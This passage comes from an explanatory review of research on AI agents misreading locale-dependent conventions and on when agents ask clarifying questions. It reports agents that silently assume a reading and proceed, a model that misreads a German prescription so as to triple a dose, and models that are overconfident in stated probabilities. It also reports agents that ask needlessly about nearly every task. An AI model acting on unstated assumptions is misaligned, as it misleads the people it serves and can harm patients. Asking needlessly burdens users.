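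Naming the locale, as in "English (en_GB)", left the average almost unchanged at 49.8%, while writing out the formatting rules raised it to 53.3%. Results from models this small are weak evidence about the best current systems, but they suggest that a locale code is a weak instruction for a model that doesn't reliably connect it with the rules. Many of the errors were unrelated to defaults. For example, the models sometimes converted "14 Uhr" (2 pm) to 2:30 pm.

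Kaye's scoring accepted both British and American date orders. The grader for a date-reasoning test in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) is likewise instructed to accept every valid reading of an ambiguous date. This is fair to the models, but it means neither test shows whether they read 03/04/2027 as a date in March or April.

Other tests may help keep American defaults in place. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, searched 11 widely used text benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units that differ between countries. American forms made up 62% to 94% of what they found. They also rewrote correct answers to DROP, a reading test, with another valid spelling, date format or time format, and the official exact-match score fell from 100% to 33%. The sample was small, so the drop could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 92 points.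 A developer who trains a model to do well on such a test has a reason to prefer American forms, though Nayeem and Rafiei didn't test whether this happens.

### Clinical shorthand

A model that assumes the wrong convention can misstate a drug dose. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl et al., 2026), a model rewrote 63 psychiatric notes in language patients could follow. One note recorded a prescription for "Escitalopram 20mg n3". In Germany, N3 is a package size, but the model wrote that the patient should take 20 mg three times a day, which is three times the antidepressant's usual maximum dose.

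The model also expanded PT to "physical therapy", though it almost certainly meant psychotherapy. Three psychiatrists checked 20 of the notes for errors and found wrongly expanded abbreviations or terms in ten. They agreed only moderately on what counted as an error, so the count is rough.

The study came out in April 2026 but used an early 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The researchers had also translated the notes into English before giving them to the model. They replaced German abbreviations with English equivalents but left "n3" unchanged. The translation therefore removed the German wording, which was the best evidence of which convention applied. The same could happen to any agent that receives its documents through a translation tool.

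How accurately a model interprets an abbreviation depends largely on how often its training text explains or uses it. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) estimated how many documents in large public training collections used each of a set of clinical abbreviations in its medical sense. For ambiguous acronyms, the correlation between these estimates and the models' accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.72. But abbreviations that are common in hospital notes are often rare online. The table compares Dolma, one of the training collections, with discharge notes from an American hospital.

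| Abbreviation | Meaning | Documents in Dolma (estimate) | Uses in the hospital's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKS | Heel-knee-shin test | 1 | 6,457 |
| AVSS | Afebrile (no fever), vital signs stable | 12 | 10,766 |
| PRN | As needed | 91,284 | 1,043,282 |
| GBM | Glioblastoma, a brain cancer | 204,479 | 1,824 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the main comparison, correctly expanded 96 of 100 abbreviations from this hospital and was the only model to get AVSS right. Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model, correctly expanded 83. Both models date from 2024, so current models can probably match them.

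The 96% measures how well a model knows one American hospital's shorthand. A model that always assumed American usage could score just as well, so the test doesn't show how a model would read a note from Berlin or Manchester. Jia and colleagues also used a second set of examples, in which every acronym has at least two meanings. Llama 3.3 70B got 76% of these right. They balanced the examples and made the models write out the expansion, because earlier work had found that a model can score high on multiple-choice versions by always choosing the most common meaning, even if it doesn't understand the context.

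### Why a fixed default is worse than scattered error

Suppose 100 people each send an agent ten ambiguous dates. Ninety of the people write the month first, and ten write the day first. One agent always assumes that the month comes first. Another has no fixed assumption but misreads one date in ten at random. Both agents read 90% of the dates correctly.

| | Always month first | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
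| Errors in 1,000 dates | 100 | about 100 |
| Errors for each month-first sender | 0 out of 10 | about 1 out of 10 |
| Errors for each day-first sender | 10 out of 10 | about 1 out of 10 |
| Errors left if the agent reads each date three times and takes the majority | 100 | about 28 |

With the fixed default, all the errors affect ten people. The agent misreads every ambiguous date they send, which the 90% figure does not show. If the developers and testers all put the month first, they will find no errors.

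Repeating the task also won't expose the error, because a fixed default gives the same wrong answer each time, whereas independent errors tend to cancel out over several attempts. A second model won't help much if it learned from similar text, just as a colleague would have been little help to the hospital staff who misread LBP.

The day-first senders may not notice quickly either, because the agent still gets all their unambiguous dates right.

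A fixed default is useful because it is predictable. Someone who knows the default can write "3 April" to avoid being misread, and an operator can correct it for a whole office with one line of instructions. Neither is possible when errors are random. But predictability helps only people who know what the agent assumes, and the people it misreads are the least likely to share the assumption or suspect it.

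### When the majority reading is the best guess

An agent with nothing else to go on makes the fewest mistakes by always choosing the most common reading. If 90% of senders put the month first in dates, always assuming so is right 90% of the time. Choosing at random in the same proportions, month first nine times in ten, is right only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

The argument for following the majority convention is sound, but the relevant majority is among the people who send the agent instructions, and it can differ from the majority in the training text. If OD means the right eye on 90% of the web pages that mention it, but "once daily" in 95% of the notes that use it at a Manchester hospital, an agent that follows the web will misread OD in nearly all of those notes.

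By this standard, some defaults in LocQA are defensible. A Spanish-speaking user is more likely to be Mexican than Honduran, so a model that must give one answer should favour Mexico's. Quoting economic output in dollars is also reasonable, because international statistics use dollars and the reader can see the currency. Erasure is much harder to defend. Most people who ask a question in French don't live in the US, so the date of the American constitution is a poor guess even by majority rule.

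The agent must also have no other evidence of which convention applies. The models that Miao and colleagues tested often gave the wrong units because they failed to use information they had about the user's country, even though their answers looked like best guesses made without it.

Counting mistakes also gives them all equal weight. A default that is right 90% of the time may be good enough for sorting old invoices by date, but not for deciding whether a glucose reading of 20 with no unit calls for insulin or sugar.

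Finally, the argument depends on the agent having to choose a reading. The model that rewrote the German prescription could have left "n3" as it was, since the pharmacist would have understood it even if the patient might not have.

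## Do AI agents ask when an instruction is ambiguous?

A model that can't tell whether 03/04/2027 is in March or April can ask the person who wrote it. AI companies tell their models to do this in some circumstances, but in most tests the models choose an interpretation and carry on without mentioning it.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. Under it, a model that is unsure what a user wants should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the trouble of asking a question. If a guess is safe, the model should generally make it and state its assumption so that the user can correct it.

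Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives similar guidance. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. Waiting for a person can cause long delays during a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, for example by sending a question and continuing in the meantime, or by making its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic considers a pause most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

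For short requests, whether a model should ask depends mainly on how serious a mistake would be in OpenAI's guidance, and on how ambiguous the request is in Anthropic's. Suppose a user asks who is on leave on 03/04/2027. Under the Model Spec, a model could answer for 3 April and say so, since a mistake would matter little. A strict reading of the constitution favours asking, though an answer covering both 3 April and 4 March would work just as well. If the user wants to cancel a booking that can't be restored, both companies' guidance favours checking first.

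Neither rule helps a model that follows its default reading of 03/04/2027 without noticing the other one.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether models ask about the ambiguities they can recognise. Ten models answered 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear, and another model checked their answers for clarifying questions. In a separate test, the ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous. The table shows five of the ten models.

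| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

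GPT-4.1 labeled three quarters of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked for clarification on only two of the 575. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, though slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones.

The word "knowing" in the title overstates how well some of these models recognized ambiguity. Qwen2.5-14B labeled clear and ambiguous questions as ambiguous at almost the same rate, so it could hardly tell them apart. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, labeling ambiguous questions as ambiguous about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. These models are now old, and the prompt also asked for an answer, which probably made them less likely to ask clarifying questions.

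Locale is one of the kinds of ambiguity that Su and Cardie distinguish. For example, "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" has different answers in the US and Britain. They don't report how often models asked for clarification on questions of this kind.

Records of real conversations also show few clarifying questions. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the turns in WildChat and Bing Chat, two sets of conversations with OpenAI models. The assistants clarified something in 2% of their turns, and the users in 6%.

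Shaikh and colleagues conclude that people clarify three times as often as language models, but this compares the models with their users, who have a different role. When people played the assistant in another set of conversations, they also clarified in only 2% of turns. The bigger difference was that users had to correct misunderstandings in 18% of their turns with the language models and 3% with the human assistants. Some of this gap may come from the tasks, since the human assistants mostly handled well-defined requests.

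Early misunderstandings also predicted later ones. In WildChat, users tried to fix a misunderstanding in 12% of turns at the start of a conversation, but in 30% of turns that came right after another such attempt. The figures for Bing Chat were 8% and 32%. Some requests are harder than others, so the first failure may not have caused the second. A wrong default reading would also produce this pattern, since an agent that misreads one date will probably misread the next.

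Shaikh and colleagues then built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. Seven models handled 96% of the requests correctly when no question was needed, but took the expected initiative in only 2% of the others. The expected responses are debatable, because they come from a program that predicts how the user will continue. For example, the expected response to "What causes tailbone pain?" is a clarifying question, but most people would just answer it.

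### Coding tasks with missing details

An agent has more reason to ask than a chatbot, because it may spend an hour working on the wrong thing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied whether agents ask, using SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from software projects. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary without most of the details. The agents received either the full report or the summary, and could question another copy of GPT-4o, which had the full report and played the user.

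The agents almost never asked when they had no instructions about asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then tried three prompts. In the mildest, they told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, and in the strongest, they told it that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model failed to ask about a summary and how often it asked about a full report, when it didn't need to.

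| Model | Mild prompt: failed to ask | Mild prompt: asked needlessly | Strong prompt: failed to ask | Strong prompt: asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

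Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds with the strong prompt. Llama asked about nearly everything, DeepSeek asked less when encouraged to ask more, and Qwen never asked. Operators therefore can't assume that "ask if anything is unclear" will work, and should test it on the model they use.

Answers helped the agents when they got them. In a separate experiment that required agents to ask, all six models solved more problems from the summaries than they did without asking. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of what it achieved with full reports, compared with 59% for DeepSeek and 54% for Llama. However, some agents made poor use of the answers. Qwen often searched the code for the files it needed to change even after the user had named them.

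Newer models also differ widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three of them in 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information, and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five set-ups of the agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 families of tasks in running software systems. The instructions varied in how clearly they identified the target and in how much harm an error could do. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the instructions didn't identify it clearly. Signs of greater potential harm had only a weak effect on what the agents did, although both companies' guidance implies that agents should ask more when a mistake would do more damage.

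### When the unclear part is a term

Two studies report results for unclear terms separately. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite 750 programming problems in three ways, by removing the goal, removing a requirement or replacing a precise term with a vague one. In an example of the third, "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" became "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'."

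When GPT-4o tried to solve the rewritten problems without asking anything, it did worst on those with vague terms.

| Version of the problem | Solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Clarified | 89.02% |
| Requirement removed | 10.37% |
| Goal removed | 9.76% |
| Precise term replaced | 6.71% |

Li and colleagues conclude that terminology is the hardest kind of ambiguity, but the differences are small. The last three percentages match 17, 16 and 11 problems out of 164, the size of HumanEval, one of the two collections they used. If the figures come from HumanEval, terminology differs from the other kinds by five or six problems.

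Their main experiment doesn't show a clear difference either. It tested eleven coding agents in conversations of up to five turns, and the agents were told to ask about anything ambiguous and not to guess. On average, their questions covered 57% of the key points for vague terms, 57% for missing goals and 59% for missing requirements. Coverage was lowest on vague terms for five agents and highest on them for three. The results for the agents' first replies can't show whether there is a difference, because the study reports identical figures by type for two different measures.

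Because the agents were told to ask, ClarEval measures how well they ask more than whether they would ask unprompted. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave no such instruction in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, a study of research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. To find out what real users leave out, they collected 176 pairs of questions in which a researcher had added information after an unsatisfactory report. In 37% of the pairs, the researcher had added a missing technical term.

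Wen and colleagues then rewrote questions from three existing tests. They replaced technical terms with general ones, removed limits such as time and place, removed preferences about the answer, or did all three. Another model classified each response by whether it asked the user, stated an assumption and proceeded, or did not acknowledge a gap. The table gives the results for ResearchQA, the largest of the three tests.

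| Agent | What was unclear | Asked | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | Terms only | 0.4% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| DR Tulu-8B | Everything | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | Terms only | 9.5% | 10.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | Everything | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | Terms only | 0.4% | 6.7% | 92.9% |
| Tongyi-DR | Everything | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

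On DeepResearch Bench, another of the tests, DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 stated an assumption about half the time when the terms were unclear, but they still seldom asked. Reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than the others in three of the four conditions. The agents may have noticed mainly the most serious gaps, so this doesn't mean that stating assumptions makes a report worse.

In one case, a question about how temperature affects the traps of the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* became a question about "a fungus". DR Tulu wrote about other species, and its score for covering what the user wanted fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Across the study, the agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so someone who checks only the citations would miss this kind of error.

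### Why models answer instead of asking

Su and Cardie argue that training discourages models from asking. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their responses, and if raters prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, models learn to answer. Su and Cardie don't test this explanation. In conversations that Shaikh and colleagues studied, language models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants, which fits the explanation. But Shaikh and colleagues also point to evidence that models tend to follow instructions even before anyone trains them to, so ratings can't be the whole cause. A better test would compare how often the same model asks before and after training on ratings.

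The tests that developers use may also discourage questions. Many allow only one response, so a model that asks a question scores nothing, whereas guessing between two equally likely readings would be right half the time. Other tests leave out unclear tasks. SWE-Bench Verified, for example, excludes problem reports that lack necessary information. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question in the experiment with summaries, yet it performs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-Bench Verified.

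The research agents DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 used the same tools and software, but GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on about 18% of the least specific ResearchQA questions and DR Tulu on about 0.2%. Training may explain the difference, because DR Tulu's developers trained it specifically to write research reports, generally from complete questions. But DR Tulu is also a small model, so the difference could have other causes.

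Context can make an ambiguous question seem clear. Su and Cardie tested this by giving models the same questions with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. None of the ten models asked for clarification on more of the ambiguous questions when it had the passages. The number fell from about 28 to 14 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 13 to two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the separate test of whether models recognise ambiguity, GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous without the passages and 62% with them, although four other models did better with them.

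This matters for agents because they usually look things up before acting. An agent told to "order PT for bed 4" might search the hospital's files. If the rehabilitation department wrote most of the pages that mention PT, the agent may find twenty examples of "physical therapy" and stop considering that PT can also mean a clotting test. The number of examples depends on how much each department writes, which may have nothing to do with what the sender meant.

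An agent may also be too occupied with the task to examine the instruction. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had one agent look for missing information and another write the code, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pair solved 69.4% of problems on shortened reports from SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

A blog post on a later version of the study, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), reports that the model solved 54.8% of the problems without asking and 70.4% with the full reports. The single agent therefore made up 41% of the difference, and the pair made up 94%. The pair asked questions about 69% of the tasks. On the rest, it did about as well as an agent that couldn't ask, so it seems to have skipped questions mostly where it didn't need them.

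Dividing the work doesn't fully solve the problem. *CONTRA* (2026) applied Edwards and Schuster's approach to four other models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the approach often missed necessary questions.

### Testing terms that are clear in two places

These studies don't show how often an agent would ask about a convention-dependent term. Most of them remove information or replace a precise word with a vague one. *AM-Bench* (2026) also uses under-specified versions of existing tasks. A reader can see that "organize the list" is vague, and a one-paragraph summary of a software fault looks incomplete. "PT" looks precise, and within each department it is. Agents might therefore ask about it less often than these results suggest, or more often if its ambiguity is as well known as that of dates.

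A matched test would measure whether agents ask by keeping the instruction the same and changing only the evidence about which convention applies. Suppose a firm has offices in London and New York, with calendar bookings on both 5 April and 4 May 2027.

| Version | Instruction | What the agent can find out | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | "Cancel the booking for 5 April 2027" | Nothing about the sender | Cancel 5 April |
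| London | "Cancel the booking for 05/04/2027" | The sender works in London and puts the day first | Cancel 5 April |
| New York | "Cancel the booking for 05/04/2027" | The sender works in New York and puts the month first | Cancel 4 May |
| No clue | "Cancel the booking for 05/04/2027" | Nothing about the sender | Ask which date |

Both readings have to be equally plausible. These two dates are a Monday and a Tuesday, but 03/04/2027 would be a poor choice because 3 April is a Saturday, when an office is less likely to have a booking. In the version with no clue, the spelling, currency and time zone must not reveal the office. A simulated sender should answer questions truthfully without volunteering that the date is ambiguous, and the agent's instructions shouldn't mention ambiguity either. In a separate session, the testers could ask the same model whether the instruction is ambiguous,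 to find out whether it missed the ambiguity or noticed it and didn't ask.

The results for each version need to stay separate, because an average would hide a fixed default. An agent that always asks would score perfectly when there is no clue but would pester people who had written "5 April". The most useful figure is how much more often the agent asks when there is no clue than when the wording is plain. By a similar measure, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored slightly below zero on Su and Cardie's questions.

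Such a test would need about 290 instructions in each version to distinguish reliably between an agent that asks 20% of the time and one that asks 30%. The instructions should cover many kinds of terms, since 300 dates would show only how an agent handles dates. They should include abbreviations, units and trade words, as well as private codes from real institutions that the model can't have learned in training. Half of the actions could be easy to undo and half permanent, to show whether agents ask more when a wrong reading would do lasting damage.

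## When is a question worth its cost, and what should it ask?

An agent that is unsure of a reading can act on its best guess or ask. Suppose the best reading is right with probability p, a wrong reading would cause a loss L, and a question that settles the matter costs c. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, because the loss occurs only if the reading is wrong, while asking costs c whatever the answer is. The agent should therefore ask when:

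(1 − p)L > c

L and c have to be in the same unit. The simplest unit is one question, so c is 1 and L is the number of questions people would accept to avoid one such mistake.

| Case | p | L | Expected loss of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose of 20, no unit | 0.989 | 1,000 | 11 | 1 | Ask |
| Glucose of 20, no unit, patient sweating and confused | 0.75 | 1,000 | 250 | 1 | Ask |
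| Glucose of 7, no unit | 0.99999 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 | Act |
| Team meeting on 05/04/2027 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | Act, and state the date used |

The losses are invented, and the glucose probabilities are those calculated earlier for a hospital where nine in ten charts use mmol/L. The agent should ask before giving insulin even if it is 99% sure of the unit, because acting is better than asking only when it is more than 99.9% sure. For the meeting, being 80% sure would be enough.

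Stating the reading takes almost no effort and lowers the expected loss further. If the sender notices a wrong date with probability q, and correcting it adds a loss of r, the expected loss is (1 − p)(qr + (1 − q)L). With q at 0.8 and r at 1, the meeting's expected loss falls from 0.5 to 0.18. Stating the reading helps the glucose patient little, because nobody can remove insulin after a nurse has injected it.

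*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that considers several things the user might want, then estimates whether it would do better by asking first or by acting now and being corrected. When simulated users could correct it with little effort, it often found no advantage in asking first. On household tasks where every instruction left out some of the user's preferences, the agent satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

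Real users may give less help than simulated ones. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 19 people answered an agent's questions and judged its plans. When a plan was wrong, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would fix it. A standard simulated user held the fact back only 7% of the time. If a date has two readings, a bare "that's wrong" leaves only one, but if a wristband colour could mean five things, it still leaves four.

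### Comparing actions

The simple rule assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose instead that giving insulin to a patient with low glucose causes a loss of 1,000, and giving sugar to a patient with high glucose causes a loss of 10. If the agent is about 98.9% sure that the glucose is high, the expected loss is 11 for insulin and 9.9 for sugar. An agent that couldn't ask would do slightly better with sugar. So it has to compare the expected losses of its actions, because the most likely reading doesn't always lead to the best action.

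A question has no value when one action is right under every reading, however uncertain the agent is. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) say an agent should act if one action suits every possibility, and ask if each possibility has a workable action but no action suits them all. For example, an agent told to check that a meeting room is free on 05/04/2027 can check both 5 April and 4 May.

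The general form of the rule comes from decision theory, where it is called the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it like this:

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b is what the agent currently believes about the user's intention, b_y is what it would believe after hearing answer y to question q, and V(b) is the expected result of the best action given belief b. The agent asks q if VoI(q) is greater than c. With two readings, equal losses and a reliable answer, VoI(q) equals (1 − p)L, as in the simple rule.

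Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate these quantities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a game that mixed animals with diagnoses, where each question deducted 0.05 points, Gemini scored 5.01 with the method and 3.65 with the best alternative. But when each question deducted 0.20 points, Gemini scored −0.96 with the method, which is worse than the 0 an agent would have scored by never asking. With accurate estimates, the method shouldn't do worse on average than never asking, so Gemini probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

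### When answers can be wrong

The person who answers may be mistaken too. If answers are wrong with probability ε, an agent that asks and does what it is told has an expected loss of c + εL. It should ask when:

(1 − p)L > c + εL

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves a version of this condition for agents that remember users' preferences. In the glucose case, an error rate of 0.5% makes the cost of asking 6, which is below 11. An error rate of 2% makes it 21, so the agent would do better to trust its own inference than to follow the answer.

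The agent would do better still to combine the two. Suppose it phones the other hospital, where whoever answers is wrong 2% of the time. If the answer is "mmol/L", the odds for mmol/L rise from 90 to 1 to about 4,400 to 1, and the expected loss of giving insulin falls to 0.2. If the answer is "mg/dL", the odds for mmol/L fall to about 1.8 to 1, and neither treatment is safe. The agent could then have a nurse retest the patient's blood on a meter whose unit is known. If that test is conclusive and costs 5, the expected cost of the whole procedure is about 1.4, because the test is needed only 3% of the time.

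Asking the same person again helps much less. In simulations of *LevelFirst* (2026), a system that sorts images into groups by asking the user a few questions, accuracy fell by about 2 points out of 100 for every 10% of answers that were wrong. Repeating a question recovered some of the loss, but only on the assumption that the second answer's error was independent of the first. That assumption fails for a nurse who wrongly believes that everyone measures glucose in mg/dL, because the nurse will give the same answer both times.

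### When the same term keeps coming back

An answer about a convention can also settle later instructions. If the sender will use the term N times, the agent should ask when:

N(1 − p)L > c

A single meeting date, with an expected loss of 0.5, doesn't justify a question, but three dates from the same colleague do, because they raise the expected loss to 1.5. The agent has a 90% chance of getting all three dates right and a 10% chance of getting all three wrong. If the colleague would notice after the first wrong date, asking prevents less loss, and N should count only the dates likely to go wrong before the colleague notices.

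The agent should ask once and record the answer, along with whose convention it is, which terms it covers and when the sender confirmed it. "Hughes, Manchester eye clinic, OD means once daily, confirmed 2 March" is much safer than "OD means once daily", which the agent might apply to a letter from Boston. In the system by Hossain and colleagues, each stored preference has a scope and a source, and the agent's confidence in it fades with time. That confidence halves in about 69 days for lasting traits and in a day and a half for passing wishes. In tests with simulated users, the system adopted 83.5% of changes in preference, and mistook 8.9% of other remarks, such as sarcasm and typing errors, for changes.

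Conventions probably change more abruptly than preferences. A doctor who has written OD the same way for 20 years may switch on the first day at a new hospital, so a change of sender, employer or software should prompt a new check, however old or new the record is. Otherwise, how soon the agent should check again depends on the loss, L. If there is a 1% chance each week that a sender has changed conventions unannounced, the agent can rely on the record for 22 weeks when interpreting a single meeting date. If L is 1,000, the record is no longer reliable enough after one week.

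### Where the numbers come from

Language models are poor judges of p. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), GPT-5.1 rated its confidence on shopping, household and website tasks. Its confidence exceeded its success rate in every test, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points depending on the test. Those ratings concerned whole tasks, so they don't show how well a model would judge the reading of one abbreviation. But Dong and colleagues also found their models less well calibrated on medical diagnosis, where mistakes matter more, than on guessing animals.

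The glucose example depends on the difference between 99% and 99.9%, which is very hard to measure. To be reasonably confident that an agent misreads fewer than one unit in 1,000, a hospital would have to check about 3,000 readings and find no errors. Few hospitals will have done that for each kind of term. So when L is large and asking is little trouble, the agent should ask even if its own estimate of p is just high enough to act on.

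Models don't always act on the probabilities they state. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave models increasingly impressive-looking evidence about questions that nobody could answer. The share of cases in which they committed to an answer rose by 48 percentage points, while their stated probabilities moved only about 3 points further from 50%. In a related test with six open models, a cutoff on the stated probabilities separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 84% accuracy, compared with 68% for the models' own decisions. The researchers chose the best cutoff after seeing the results, which inflates the 84% figure. Still, it may be safer to have the model estimate p and let ordinary software compare (1 − p)L with c.

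L is easier to deal with because the agent seldom needs its exact value. At odds of 90 to 1, the agent should ask if a wrong treatment is worse than 91 questions, and it obviously is. At 90% sure of a meeting date, it should ask if moving the meeting is worse than answering ten questions, and most people would rather move the meeting. Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Clarify When Necessary*, though, that some users value speed while others value care, and that many ambiguous requests have one dominant reading. For example, somebody "from Boston" is rarely from Boston, Georgia. An operator could set c and L for each type of action, so that the agent doesn't have to guess how much a cancelled booking matters.

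The hardest problem is a second reading that the agent has never considered. The agent then sets p to 1, so the expected loss is zero however large L is. Reserving some probability for unknown readings doesn't work well when a mistake is serious. If L is 1,000, a reserve of just 0.1% adds an expected loss of 1 to every term in every prescription. The agent would then ask about every term, which is more questions than any ward could answer.

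An easier remedy is to look for other readings in a separate step before acting, for example by listing what each abbreviation, unit and date would mean in another country or department. This might work because, as Su and Cardie found, models recognise many ambiguities when asked about them directly. It won't reveal the meaning of a code used on only one ward.

### Making agents ask

Researchers have tried to build this kind of judgement into agents with prompts and with training. Matsnev's method uses only a prompt. Before each step, the agent separately scores its confidence in the action and its doubt about the request. The doubt score is 0 if the request has exactly one interpretation, 0.5 if a detail is open, and 1 if critical details are missing. If it reaches 0.5, the agent has to ask. With a single confidence score, low confidence could mean either that the task is hard or that the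 request is unclear, and only an unclear request calls for a question.

Matsnev tested five models on 100 shopping tasks and 100 household tasks, after removing details from half of them. The measure was F1, which is high only if the agent asks about most of the unclear tasks and few of the clear ones. On the household tasks, the method averaged 0.68, 73% better than a prompt with a single confidence score. Results varied widely by model. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 83% of the unclear requests, and GPT-5.1 on 11%. The longer prompt also seems to have distracted the agents slightly, since they completed 27.0% of tasks across all the tests when using it and 28.6% when using the simpler prompt.

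Average F1 on the household tasks also fell as the cutoff rose, from 0.71 at 0.25 to 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.50 at 0.75. Under the simple rule, the right cutoff depends on the task. The agent should ask once its chance of being wrong exceeds c/L, which is 0.2 for the meeting and 0.001 for the glucose reading. A scale with three marked points is too coarse for a cutoff of 0.001.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small separate model to watch an agent work and decide after each step whether to put a question to the user. In simplified form, its reward for a question was:

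reward = log P(goal, given the question and answer) − log P(goal, given neither)

The goal is what the user really wanted, which the training program had access to and the agent didn't. A useful answer makes the true goal look more probable, so the reward is positive. The reward for not asking is zero, and the reward for a question that only adds clutter can be negative.

They tested it with five agents on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without the training asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell slightly, to 23.0%. In another test, they varied the maximum number of questions. Success rose from about 15% to over 21% at moderate limits, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. *Asking What Matters* (2026) similarly reports that, in software tasks, longer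 lists of questions didn't consistently raise success and contained a smaller share that the user could answer.

Information gain measures how much the agent learns, but not how much that knowledge matters. A question that moves p from 50% to 100% earns the same reward whether the term affects a meeting or an insulin dose. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make this objection to information gain in general. An alternative is to reward the result, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) does. The paper trained a model to ask about pictures that users wanted it to generate, and rewarded it for the share of missing details it recovered. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model produced closer matches to the intended picture and asked fewer questions than the original model.

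Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with *CIGAsk*, which has separate rewards for when to ask and how. The first gave the model a bonus for asking about ambiguous questions, and a penalty for failing to ask about them or for asking about clear ones. The second depended on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer, measured with a copy of the model that didn't change during training. The table shows the results on 1,952 questions about company accounts when they removed each reward. The last column scores the final answers from 0 to 1 in cases where the model had asked something.

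| Rewards used | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Quality of answers after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87% | 26% | 0.77 |
| Only for how to ask | 17% | 4% | 0.73 |
| Only for when to ask | 76% | 17% | 0.70 |
| Neither | 9% | 4% | 0.66 |

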